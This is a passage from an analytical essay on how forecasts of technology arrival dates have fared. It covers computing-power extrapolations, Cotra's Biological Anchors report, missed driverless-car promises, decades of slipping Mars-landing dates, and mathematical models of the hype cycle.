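Kurzweil called his more general answer to the end of any particular trend *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In *Where will technology lead us?* (2002), he described plotting 49 computing devices from the previous century and finding that they lay on one exponential curve. The devices used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covered only the last of these. He argued that three-dimensional computing would take over when flat chips reached their limits.

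Moravec's history of chip-making offers some support. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that integrated circuits were close to their limits. Progress then sped up as the industry, now in need of solutions, developed ones that had existed in research laboratories for years. The engineers had barely noticed them because they were focused on perfecting the established process. Moravec therefore discounted similar warnings in 1996.

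The argument is weak because it doesn't establish how long the gap between one technology and the next will be. Five technologies give only four transitions, all from a century in which a successor happened to be ready in time. If there were a ten-year pause before the sixth, and computing power would otherwise have doubled every 18 months, machines would end the pause about 100 times slower than the curve implied, and every date read from it would slip by ten years. Yet on a logarithmic chart covering more than a century, the pause might look like a small dent. Kurzweil could be right that growth is exponential in the long run and still be wrong about 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he considers the outcome inevitable, but that wouldn't make its date predictable.

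The next technology is also hard to predict. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start appearing in chips within about a decade. They did not reach ordinary processors, and most of the extra computing power came from parallel designs.

Even an unbroken trend in computer power across the whole market may not predict the power available to AI programs. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more researchers.

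### Biological anchors and the wrong parameter

Moravec's dates were for a computer that could run a humanlike mind. He mentioned only in passing that training such a program might take factory machines a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own computer. The central quantity in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report was the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

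Her "anchors" were several guesses at this number, based on biology. The lowest was the computation that one brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10^41. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fell between these. She gave each anchor a weight, then looked for the year when a developer could afford the required computation. That year depends on how much developers will spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the operations needed.

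Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress proved much too slow. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. The only study she could draw on had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, and she adjusted that to a slower rate. A later estimate for language models was about eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. By 2026 most of her other inputs looked roughly right, so the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for much of the difference between her median of 2050 and the earlier dates people have since got from the same model.

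A more suspicious explanation is that 2050 already sounded respectable, and that a more aggressive value for one input would have been offset by more cautious values for others. Cotra changed several parts of the model when she moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, and she said the change came mostly from thinking and conversation rather than from events. This supports the suspicion, since there had evidently been room for other reasonable choices. However, there was only one study of algorithmic progress when she wrote, which limited her freedom on the parameter that mattered most. The suspicion can't really be tested, but it is a reason for modellers to publish how far the date moves when each input changes.

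### Promises of driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a more complete test, because many of the dates have passed. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). It would carry ride-hailing customers first and go on sale to consumers later. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) traces the promises of Tesla's Elon Musk back to 2013. More promises appear in Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and in *In the age of AI advances, self-driving cars turned out to be...* (Piper, 2020). Rodney Brooks has collected many others, including one by Jaguar Land Rover that he marked as missed (Brooks, 2025).

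| Speaker | Promise | Promised year | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2013 | Tesla makes self-driving cars | 2016 | Missed; later dates of 2018 and 2020 also missed | Rinehart; Piper |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed | Gizmodo |
| General Motors, Toyota and Honda, mid-2010s | Self-driving cars | 2020 | Missed | Piper |
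| Waymo, mid-2010s | Self-driving cars | 2020 | Partly met by a small driverless taxi service near Phoenix | Piper |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed | Gizmodo |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Ford's partner company Argo AI closed in 2022 | Durbin |
| Jaguar Land Rover, by 2017 | Fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Missed | Brooks |
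| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed | Rinehart |

Few of these speakers published a calculation, but their optimism had a measurable trend behind it. California required companies to report how often a test driver had to take over from the software. Google's cars, later Waymo's, averaged about 1,200 miles between interventions in 2015 and about 5,100 in 2016. The figure then rose only to about 5,600 in 2017 and 11,000 in 2018. These numbers are rough because they depend on where the cars drove and what the company counted.

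A change of that size would greatly affect a date. Suppose a company in 2016 needed its cars to become 50 times as reliable. If reliability kept improving fourfold a year, as it did from 2015 to 2016, this would take just under three years. At the average rate of the next two years, about 1.5-fold a year, it would take about ten.

In 2024, Musk said that Tesla expected to start fully autonomous, unsupervised driving in Texas and California the following year. By Brooks's count, it was the eleventh year in a row that he had predicted this milestone for the next year. His date moved one year later each year, a slip rate of 1, so it stayed one year away.

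Other executives became vaguer. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. Brooks quotes him later, as head of Aurora, expecting them to join traffic gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". The two remarks describe somewhat different milestones, so they don't show exactly how far his forecast slipped, but the later one puts widespread use around the middle of the century. Dan Ammann, who ran General Motors' driverless unit Cruise, also backed away from earlier dates around 2019, calling large-scale deployment "the engineering challenge of our generation", as Quartz reported.

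Cruise did later open a regular service in central San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed the unit in December 2024.

### The robotaxis that did arrive

Alphabet's Waymo kept expanding. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It served five American cities at the end of 2025. In early September 2026 it served 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and it soon reported 15. In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

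Regulators' data confirm that use is high. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, although the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

The safety figures are good, but they come from Waymo itself. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) repeats the company's figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

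People who predicted self-driving cars in the 2010s usually meant private cars that could go wherever their owners wanted without help. Waymo instead runs taxis in areas it has mapped, and remote staff advise cars that get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that responses were delayed and stationary Waymos blocked intersections (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Waymo also withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

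By the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 executive predictions on Brooks's list had come due, and he counts none as fulfilled. He doesn't consider a car driverless if it needs remote human help, though a passenger reasonably might. By then, Amazon's Zoox was carrying passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. That closely resembles what Ford had promised for 2021, but it came about four years late and from another company.

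Promises of widespread use did much worse than executives' promises that a driverless service would exist, which were wrong by a few years. Zimmer forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021. That still hasn't happened, so nobody can yet measure how far off he was. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or roughly 550,000 a day. Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000.

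### Dropping, moving and keeping a date

Urmson in effect dropped his date by giving a range of decades, which leaves almost nothing to check in the near future. This avoids another embarrassing miss, and it may also be honest when nobody knows how much work remains. Musk moved his date instead. Moving a date by a year is reasonable if a specific delay set the work back a year. But if a forecaster says year after year that success is close and is wrong each time, the failures are evidence against the claim, and the forecaster should predict a longer wait or be less confident about the date.

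In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million small computers and match the brain's power in about ten years. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this, and he estimated about twenty years if governments made an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. His date had moved from about 1984 to the late 1990s, mainly because the funding it depended on had not come. When an AI supercomputer also began to look unlikely in the 1980s, he instead worked out when ordinary computers would become powerful enough.

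After *Mind Children*, Moravec kept his predicted date but changed the assumptions behind it. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and lowered the target price of a matching computer from $10,000 to $1,000. These changes required a further hundredfold improvement in computing power per dollar, which takes ten years if it doubles every 18 months. He still arrived at about 2030 because newer data showed computing costs falling faster. It is a little suspicious that the faster growth offset the harder target so neatly. But he published the brain estimate, price and growth rate separately, so anyone could update the growth rate and calculate a new date. The executives who promised driverless cars mostly gave a year without a calculation, so outsiders could do little to test or revise the date before it passed.

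## What happened to forecasts of manned space travel, and is AI alike?

Manned spaceflight has a longer record of forecasts than driverless cars. In the 1960s, engineers had good reasons to expect a Moon base and a landing on Mars within their own careers. Vehicles had been getting faster for sixty years, and NASA was on course to put people on the Moon by 1970. Speeds then stopped rising. Presidents, commissions and company founders have kept setting dates for Mars, and several writers have wondered whether forecasts of human-level AI will follow the same pattern.

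### Sixty years of rising speed

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier at about 700 miles an hour in 1947, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,000 in 1961. In 1969 astronauts on a lunar flight reached 24,790 miles an hour, according to the National Space Society, an American association that promotes space settlement.

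Over those 66 years the top speed doubled about every seven years, and after 1947 it doubled about every four years. If the slower rate had continued, the fastest travellers of 2026 would be moving at about 8 million miles an hour, a little over 1% of the speed of light. At the faster rate, they would have passed a third of the speed of light.

Some people took such curves seriously. *The Futurists*, a Time essay from the period, said that forecasting's "basic tool is extrapolation from yesterday and today". In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, concluded from a speed chart that manned vehicles would reach nearly infinite speeds by 1982.

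A chart like this can mislead because it joins up machines that people built for different purposes. The 1969 record came from the choice of destination. A spacecraft must reach about 25,000 miles an hour to escape the Earth's gravity, and one returning from the Moon falls back at about the same speed. Going much faster would have required somebody to pay for a trip to somewhere farther away. Aeroplane speeds levelled off at about the same time. The X-15 rocket plane reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, and the record for a manned jet, 2,193 miles an hour, dates from 1976.

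### What the experts expected in 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six expert panels about the next fifty years. One panel dealt with space and another with automation, so readers can directly compare the study's forecasts of spaceflight and intelligent machines.

The study used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to get a group judgement without a meeting. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. For many events, the experts estimated the year by which the event had an even chance of happening. The organisers then reported the majority view and some of the dissenters' reasons, without names, and asked again. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included William Pickering, who ran NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov.

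Gordon and Helmer combined the answers into descriptions of the world in 1984 and in 2000. By 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, which the questionnaire defined as ten men staying indefinitely. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars. The median forecast for the Mars landing was probably well before 2000, because the list of space events appears to be in order of median date and places the landing just before the manufacture of rocket propellant on the Moon, which had a median of 1990.

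| Event | Even chance by (middle half of answers) | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | Achieved in 1969 |
| Manned flights past Mars and Venus | 1984 | None |
| Permanent lunar base | 1984 | None |
| Propellant manufactured on the Moon | 1990 (1980–2020) | None |
| Manned landing on Mars | 2000, probably 1990 | None |
| Commercial rocket transport between places on Earth | 2000 (1985–never) | None |
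| Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not by 1990 or 2000; language models of the 2020s can take such tests |

The lunar base is more than forty years late. No machine was close to meeting the IQ forecast in 1990, and it is unclear whether one has met it since, or when. Language models can answer printed questions with diagrams, as the panel required, but their training data may have included published test questions, so a high score is hard to interpret.

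The 1990 date came after the organisers changed their question. They first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about the IQ test instead, and the median was 1995. In the last round they explained that the machine need only behave as if it understood the questions, and the median moved to 1990. Gordon and Helmer cite this as an example of clearer wording leading to agreement. But passing an IQ test is a much easier milestone than surpassing every human mind, so much of the new agreement may have come from changing the question.

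The experts were also overconfident. Three of the panels, including those on space and automation, gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for an even chance. At that ratio, an event with an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, would be 90% likely by 2000, and a Mars landing with an even chance by 1990 would be 90% likely by about 2011.

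These misses shouldn't count as separate failures, though, because the base, the propellant factory and the Mars landing all depended on the same few governments continuing to pay. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space experts agreed remarkably closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable the experts expected to keep. Hearing one another's answers brought them closer still. When the organisers repeated a question to the space panel, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to 63% of its earlier width, even though the experts had learned nothing new about future budgets from the exchange.

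The panels were too conservative about population growth, which they expected to slow more than it did. They predicted 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that they predicted 8 billion for 2100, a figure the world had nearly reached by 2020.

The forecasts for space travel and automation failed for different reasons. After 1969 American engineers knew how to send people to the Moon, but the government stopped paying them to do it. Computer hardware kept improving long after 1964, but nobody knew how to write a program with general intelligence.

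### The budget fell before the landing

NASA spent about $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of all federal spending. By 1975 its annual spending had fallen to about $3.3 billion and prices had risen by about two thirds, so its budget bought only a third as much as in 1966. In the 2020s NASA's share of federal spending was about 0.4%.

The decline began three years before the first Moon landing, when the main development work on Apollo was nearly finished. In August 1968 NASA decided not to build any more Saturn V Moon rockets beyond the fifteen it had already ordered. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

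The most ambitious official plan for Mars came after the cuts had started. In September 1969 the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice-President Spiro Agnew, told President Nixon that NASA could send people to Mars as early as 1981 if it worked as fast as possible. The group also offered slower programmes, with a first expedition in 1983, in 1986 or at a date to be decided. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V, presented a schedule in which two ships with nuclear engines, each carrying six people, would leave Earth orbit in November 1981 and reach Mars the following August.

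These programmes would have cost around $8 billion to $10 billion a year at their peak, about twice what NASA was then spending. In March 1970 Nixon replied that space would have to compete with other national priorities. He approved only one of the group's main proposals, the space shuttle, in 1972.

Von Braun had been far more cautious in 1954, when he wrote in *Collier's* that people would certainly go to Mars, but that it would take "a century or more". By 1969 his date had moved from 2054 at the earliest to 1982, a slip rate of about minus 5. Most of this change was reasonable, since he had seen rockets improve from small missiles to the Saturn V. But he had much less reason to think that the government would double NASA's budget after three years of cuts.

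AI researchers have similarly moved their predicted dates much earlier since 2022. Von Braun's case shows that real technical progress can bring a date much closer without making it reliable, if the date also depends on something the progress doesn't affect. It doesn't suggest that the AI researchers are wrong.

### The von Braun paradigm

Space historians use the name "von Braun paradigm" for a fixed sequence of projects: a reusable shuttle, a space station, a base on the Moon and an expedition to Mars. Von Braun presented the sequence to the American public in the *Collier's* articles of 1952 to 1954. Each project was supposed to make the next one affordable. The shuttle would carry parts and crews cheaply into orbit. At the station, workers would assemble ships too large to launch in one piece. These ships would go to the Moon first, and longer experience there would prepare crews for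 Mars.

Engineers within NASA thought along similar lines. In the 1960s Faget and Purser, in *From Mercury to Mars*, argued that the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes, followed by a space station, would provide "a sound base for manned interplanetary flight". (Faget was the main designer of the Mercury capsule.)

Apollo departed from the sequence by skipping the shuttle and the station. NASA had a deadline, so it launched each expedition on a single huge rocket. This was the quickest way to the Moon, but it left little that could make later trips cheaper. After 1969, planners returned to the shuttle and the station and proposed them together. Nixon approved only the shuttle, so NASA had no money to build the station that the shuttle was meant to supply.

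The space shuttle didn't make transport cheap. NASA had hoped for around fifty flights a year but flew 135 in thirty years, at an average cost of about $1.5 billion per flight, counting the whole programme. This should have cast doubt on everything planned after it, because the case for assembling Mars ships in orbit depended on cheap launches.

President Reagan approved a space station in 1984. *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020), a historical account of planning in that period, explains that any equipment to make the station a "spaceport" would have to come later, if a future president agreed. Supporters could therefore still see the station as a step toward Mars, although nobody had paid for that equipment. Astronauts have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but nobody has assembled a Mars ship there.

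A fixed sequence of projects lets planners keep a distant goal despite setbacks. They can count a finished project as progress towards Mars, and if a government cancels one, they can propose it again as the obvious next step. Either way, they don't have to ask whether anyone will pay for the last and most expensive part.

*Visions of Spaceflight* describes American planning for the Moon and beyond as "virtually moribund" from the early 1970s until it revived, first outside NASA. At the Case for Mars conferences of 1981 and 1984, enthusiasts drew up plans for a permanent base because Apollo had left no lasting foothold on the Moon. AI researchers also largely stopped announcing dates in the mid-1970s. In both fields, many people reacted to the disappointment at the time, and others later set new dates.

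### New dates for Mars

In 1986 the National Commission on Space, a panel Congress had set up, proposed settlements "from the highlands of the Moon to the plains of Mars" and suggested that people could reach Mars by 2015. In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush announced that Americans would return to the Moon to stay and then go on to Mars. NASA's plan would have cost around $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused to fund it.

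Bush nevertheless set a deadline of 2019 for a Mars landing in a speech in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Mars Visit by 2014, Station on Moon Urged* (1991) reported that a presidential panel had proposed landing even earlier, in 2014, using nuclear rockets and a permanent settlement on the Moon. In 2004 President George W. Bush promised a return to the Moon by 2020, followed by a trip to Mars, for which he set no date. President Obama cancelled the lunar programme in 2010. He expected astronauts to orbit Mars by the mid-2030s and to land later.

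| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Landing on Mars | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Von Braun | 2054 or later | 100 years or more |
| 1964 | Gordon and Helmer's space panel | 2000 at the latest | 36 years at most |
| 1969 | Von Braun | 1982 | 13 years |
| 1986 | National Commission on Space | 2015 | 29 years |
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | 2019 | 29 years |
| 1991 | Presidential panel | 2014 | 23 years |
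| 2004 | George W. Bush | No date | n/a |
| 2010 | Barack Obama | After the mid-2030s | More than 25 years |
| 2017 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 2025 | 8 years |
| 2025 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | 2029 to 2031 | 4 to 6 years |

From 1986 to 2010, every American official who gave a date put Mars between 23 and about 30 years away. The old complaint that human-level AI is always twenty years away therefore fits Mars better than AI. The date moved back at least 53 years in the 41 years between von Braun's 1969 schedule and Obama's 2010 speech, a slip rate of about 1.3 years per year. However, these statements came from different people and were mostly political goals. A president who sets a goal 29 years ahead leaves his successors nearly all the cost and any embarrassment if the goal is missed.

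Musk's dates have been much closer, since he controls a company that builds rockets. In 2017 he hoped to launch the first crew to Mars in 2024, implying a landing around 2025. In 2025 he thought a landing was possible in 2029 and more likely in 2031. His date had moved four to six years in eight years, a slip rate of 0.5 to 0.75. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon first.

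NASA's current lunar programme, Artemis, has followed yet another pattern. Early in 2019 NASA was aiming for a landing in 2028. Vice-President Mike Pence then told it to land by 2024. The date slipped to 2025, then 2026, then 2027, and in February 2026 NASA rearranged the missions and planned the first landing for 2028, four years after Pence's deadline but the same year as in the plan he overruled. In April 2026 four astronauts flew round the Moon and back, the first people to travel so far since 1972. Artemis has been slow and expensive, but Congress has kept funding it, and the predicted wait for a landing has fallen from nine years in 2019 to two in 2026.

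### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how progress in AI might stop. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates minds that surpass people in every intellectual respect. He still thought this was the most likely outcome, short of a catastrophe, but wanted to consider alternatives.

In Vinge's scenario, programmers never learn how to exploit the increasing power of computers, and their largest projects fail so badly that companies abandon them. Customers then have less reason to buy more powerful hardware, so manufacturers improve it more slowly. Moore's law ends even though engineers may not have reached any physical limit. With fewer new machines, research into the materials for making them also declines. People have superb entertainment and enormous databases, and by 2040 ageing enthusiasts are asking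 what happened to the Singularity. Vinge calls the early part of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

This matters for forecasts like Moravec's, which took the growth of computing power as given. Manufacturers spend heavily on developing better chips because they expect to sell them. A forecaster who extrapolates hardware progress therefore also assumes that people will keep finding profitable uses for better chips.

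Later in the same talk, Vinge described the years from 1957 to about 1980 as a time of proper pioneering in spaceflight. Since then, he said, putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit had continued to cost $5,000 to $10,000. (The shuttle cost several times more, counting its whole budget.) High launch costs also made the cargo expensive, because builders had to make everything unusually light and reliable. He opposed any large new programme of manned spaceflight that didn't first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

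Vinge brought up the space record because he thought settlements away from Earth would give humanity its best chance of long-term survival, not as evidence that AI would stall. Still, both parts of the talk describe a similar problem, in which a technology stops improving because too few customers want the next version at its current price, and it remains expensive because there are too few customers.

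### What happened to launch costs after 2007

SpaceX first reached orbit in 2008, the year after Vinge's talk, and began landing and reusing its boosters in the following decade. In the mid-2020s it charged about $70 million for a Falcon 9 launch. The rocket can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when SpaceX recovers the booster, so the price was about $4,000 a kilogram, or roughly $2,600 in 2007 dollars. That is between a quarter and a half of the price Vinge quoted.

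This is a large improvement, but well short of the tenfold cut Vinge asked for. SpaceX's costs are lower than its prices. Musk said in 2020 that launching a reused Falcon 9 could cost as little as $15 million, or less than $1,000 a kilogram. That would come close to the target, though it is the company's own figure and excludes fixed costs such as development.

Launch costs fell because buyers appeared. Vinge had suggested that governments or large corporations promise a set amount of business to anyone who could reach a given price. NASA did something similar when it hired SpaceX to carry cargo to the space station, and commercial satellite operators later became customers too. SpaceX then became its own largest customer by launching thousands of Starlink satellites, which provide internet access to paying subscribers.

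The recovery took a long time. According to a passage about the state of technology in 1985, which the National Space Society also publishes, engineers were already using supercomputers to design spacecraft that would "drastically reduce the cost of space travel". That was right about the direction of costs but about thirty years early, and anyone who concluded in 2007 that launch costs would never fall would have been wrong within a decade. Cheaper launches still haven't brought anyone to Mars, because a crew also needs a way to land heavy equipment, survive for years and return, and somebody has to pay for it.

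### Brooks's scorecard and Cegłowski's aeroplanes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks sees the same kind of overconfidence in spaceflight and AI. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. He expected people to reach Mars no earlier than 2032, while Musk was still talking about 2024. He also predicted that before 2048 no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

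His scorecard is useful because he fixed the wording and dates in advance. It covers many milestones, so he can't later pick only the ones that support him. But many of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so every year without an arrival counts in their favour. They are a much better test of whether other people were too optimistic than of whether he is too pessimistic. The Mars prediction can fail before 2032 only if somebody gets there, and until then it provides little evidence about AI.

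While Brooks mostly compares how people make promises, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski compares how technologies grow. In a 2014 talk, *Web Design: The First 100 Years*, he described aviation as an industry that once expected exponential progress to continue. Airliners had gone from wood and fabric to jets within a few decades, so engineers planned for supersonic travel and beyond. Yet modern airliners look much like the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and fly no faster. He suspected that computers, like airliners, would become good enough for most purposes.

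Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so a supersonic aeroplane burns far more fuel per passenger. Concorde, which could cruise at twice the speed of sound, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it regularly, and few passengers would pay the fare. Airlines and manufacturers concentrated instead on cost, safety and range, which continued to improve. According to the National Space Society, about half a million people a year crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1935, and more than 25 million a year flew across by 1985.

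If AI follows the same pattern, companies might stop trying to make systems more intelligent and compete on making them cheaper. Human-level AI would then be less likely to arrive by the forecast date, even if the industry kept growing. But "good enough" is less clear for intelligence than for flight speed. A passenger gains only a few hours from a faster flight, whereas an employer could keep finding uses for more capable software until the software could do nearly every job. Demand might still run out earlier if each improvement cost more than the extra work was worth.

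### The price of the next step

Both rockets and AI become expensive quickly as their makers push for better performance. For a rocket this follows from an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the rocket's total change in speed, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Rearranging the equation gives m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/u). Even with hydrogen and oxygen, the best fuel in regular use, the exhaust moves at only about 4.5 kilometres per second. Each additional 4.5 kilometres per second of rocket speed multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. An extra 11 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Apollo flights, multiplies it by more than eleven. Steady gains in speed therefore require exponential growth in starting mass.

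AI development seems comparable to rocketry in that steady gains require exponentially more resources. When developers train larger language models, the models' prediction errors tend to fall by a fixed proportion each time the computing power is multiplied by a fixed amount.

AI differs from rocketry in how quickly its resources become cheaper. Chemists can't get much more energy out of hydrogen and oxygen than they could in the 1960s, whereas computing power has become far cheaper since then, and better algorithms have reduced how much of it developers need. If both kinds of saving slowed sharply, AI would resemble rocketry much more closely.

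Physical limits are a poor way to distinguish AI from manned space travel. Nothing in physics prevents people from landing on Mars, and since human brains exist, nothing in physics rules out human-level intelligence in a small, low-powered device. In either case, a forecaster can't work out from physical possibility alone when somebody will find a way to do it and a reason to pay for it.

### Who pays, and for what

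Apollo's one important customer was the American government, which wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. Once it had done so, later landings were worth much less to it. When Congress cut the budget, there was no private buyer for a Moon base.

The strongest objection to the analogy is probably that AI companies can earn money from each improvement on the way toward human level, as SpaceX does from satellite launches on the way to Mars. AI developers already have many customers who pay for systems well below that level. A program that can do a tenth of an office worker's tasks may be worth buying, unlike a spaceship that can carry a crew a tenth of the way to Mars. AI developers can also try out many ideas in a few weeks, while the planets are well placed for a trip to Mars only about every 26 months.

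AI sales may not cover the cost of the next improvement. AI companies rely heavily on investors who expect much greater profits later, and the most advanced systems come from a few firms. If those investors lost confidence, development could slow abruptly even if many people still used the existing products. Like the satellite business and unlike Apollo, AI has products to sell today, but its most expensive research depends on a few funders, as Apollo did.

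The history of manned space travel shows that a trend can stop for lack of buyers even when engineers know how to continue it. Anyone who predicts human-level AI from rising computing power should therefore say who will pay for the increase, and why they will keep paying if the next few systems disappoint. The possibility that buyers will stop paying is a good reason to put a wider range around a predicted date, but not by itself a reason to move the date later, since we can't infer from space travel how likely AI's buyers are to stop.

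Spaceflight is also a biased comparison, because people choose it for having stalled. Someone who chose the number of transistors on a chip or the price of solar panels could point to decades of progress despite repeated warnings that it would end. To find out how often technologies stall, researchers would need a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The 1964 study provides a rough one. Bauman finds that many of its forecasts came true, including oral contraception, artificial organs and automatic translation, but she doesn't check whether they arrived on time.

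## Does the hype cycle explain which expectations survive?

The hype cycle is the best-known attempt at a general rule about how expectations rise and fall. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the American research company Gartner, noticed that promising technologies seemed to disappoint people before they succeeded. *A model for picking technology winners?* (Davidson, 2009) lists the stages she saw as hype, disappointment, a first success, a period of learning and acceptance by customers. If most technologies went through these stages, a slump would be a normal part of success, and forecasters would have some reason to keep their beliefs through one.

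### Gartner's curve

Gartner's hype cycle plots expectations against time. Expectations first rise to the "peak of inflated expectations" after a breakthrough or a well-publicised product. Early users then find that the technology works badly or doesn't pay, and expectations drop into the "trough of disillusionment". A few persistent users learn what it is good for, and expectations climb the "slope of enlightenment" to the "plateau of productivity", a steady level of everyday use. This plateau means success, unlike a plateau in capability. According to Gartner, the cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies "fall off along the way".

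Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain the shape as two curves merged into one. The first is a bell of excitement, which rises as people pick up one another's enthusiasm and falls when they meet the technology's limits. The second is an S-curve of technical maturity. A simple way to write them is:

E(t) = a × exp(−(t − p)² / 2w²)

M(t) = c / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

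H(t) = E(t) + M(t)

Here E is excitement, M is maturity, H is the hype curve and t is time in years. The bell has height a, a peak in year p and a width set by w. The S-curve levels off at c, reaches half that height in year m and rises more steeply if k is larger.

Suppose excitement peaks at 60 points in year 3, with w = 1, and maturity eventually reaches 40 points, with its midpoint in year 8 and k = 1.

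| Year | Excitement | Maturity | Total (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.4 | 0.1 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 0.7 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

The total peaks in year 3, bottoms out around year 6 and then recovers to nearly 40. The trough appears because excitement fades before the technology is ready. If the technology reached the midpoint of maturity in year 4 instead of year 8, the total would fall from about 71 to about 35 and then settle at 40, so there would hardly be a trough.

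If the technology is instead a dead end, c is zero and the total is 60.0 in year 3 and 36.4 in year 4, each less than one point below the figure for the successful technology. An investor most needs to tell the two technologies apart while expectations are collapsing, but can't do so from the hype curve alone.

Adding excitement to technical maturity is also somewhat arbitrary, because the two don't share a unit. The equations contain six adjustable numbers, enough for a modeller to fit a technology that slumps, one that never slumps and one that dies. The sum reproduces the hype cycle's curve but doesn't predict whether any particular technology will follow it.

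Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, tried to derive the boom and bust from how people share information. In their model, enthusiastic reports about a new technology enter a public pool at a steady rate. Experts read the oldest reports first. If a report has waited less than a fixed time T, the expert replaces it with a fresh enthusiastic one. If it has waited longer, the expert discards it, because people have had time to discover the technology's flaws. The number of reports in the pool represents the public's expectations.

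The pool grows at first because the experts discard nothing. As it grows, reports wait longer to be read, until the waits exceed T and the experts discard one report after another. If λ reports arrive each year and the experts can read μ, the pool peaks at μT reports and the cycle lasts T × [2 + λ/(μ − λ) + (μ − λ)/μ] years. When λ is 100, μ is 200 and T is two years, the pool peaks at 400 reports and the cycle lasts seven years.

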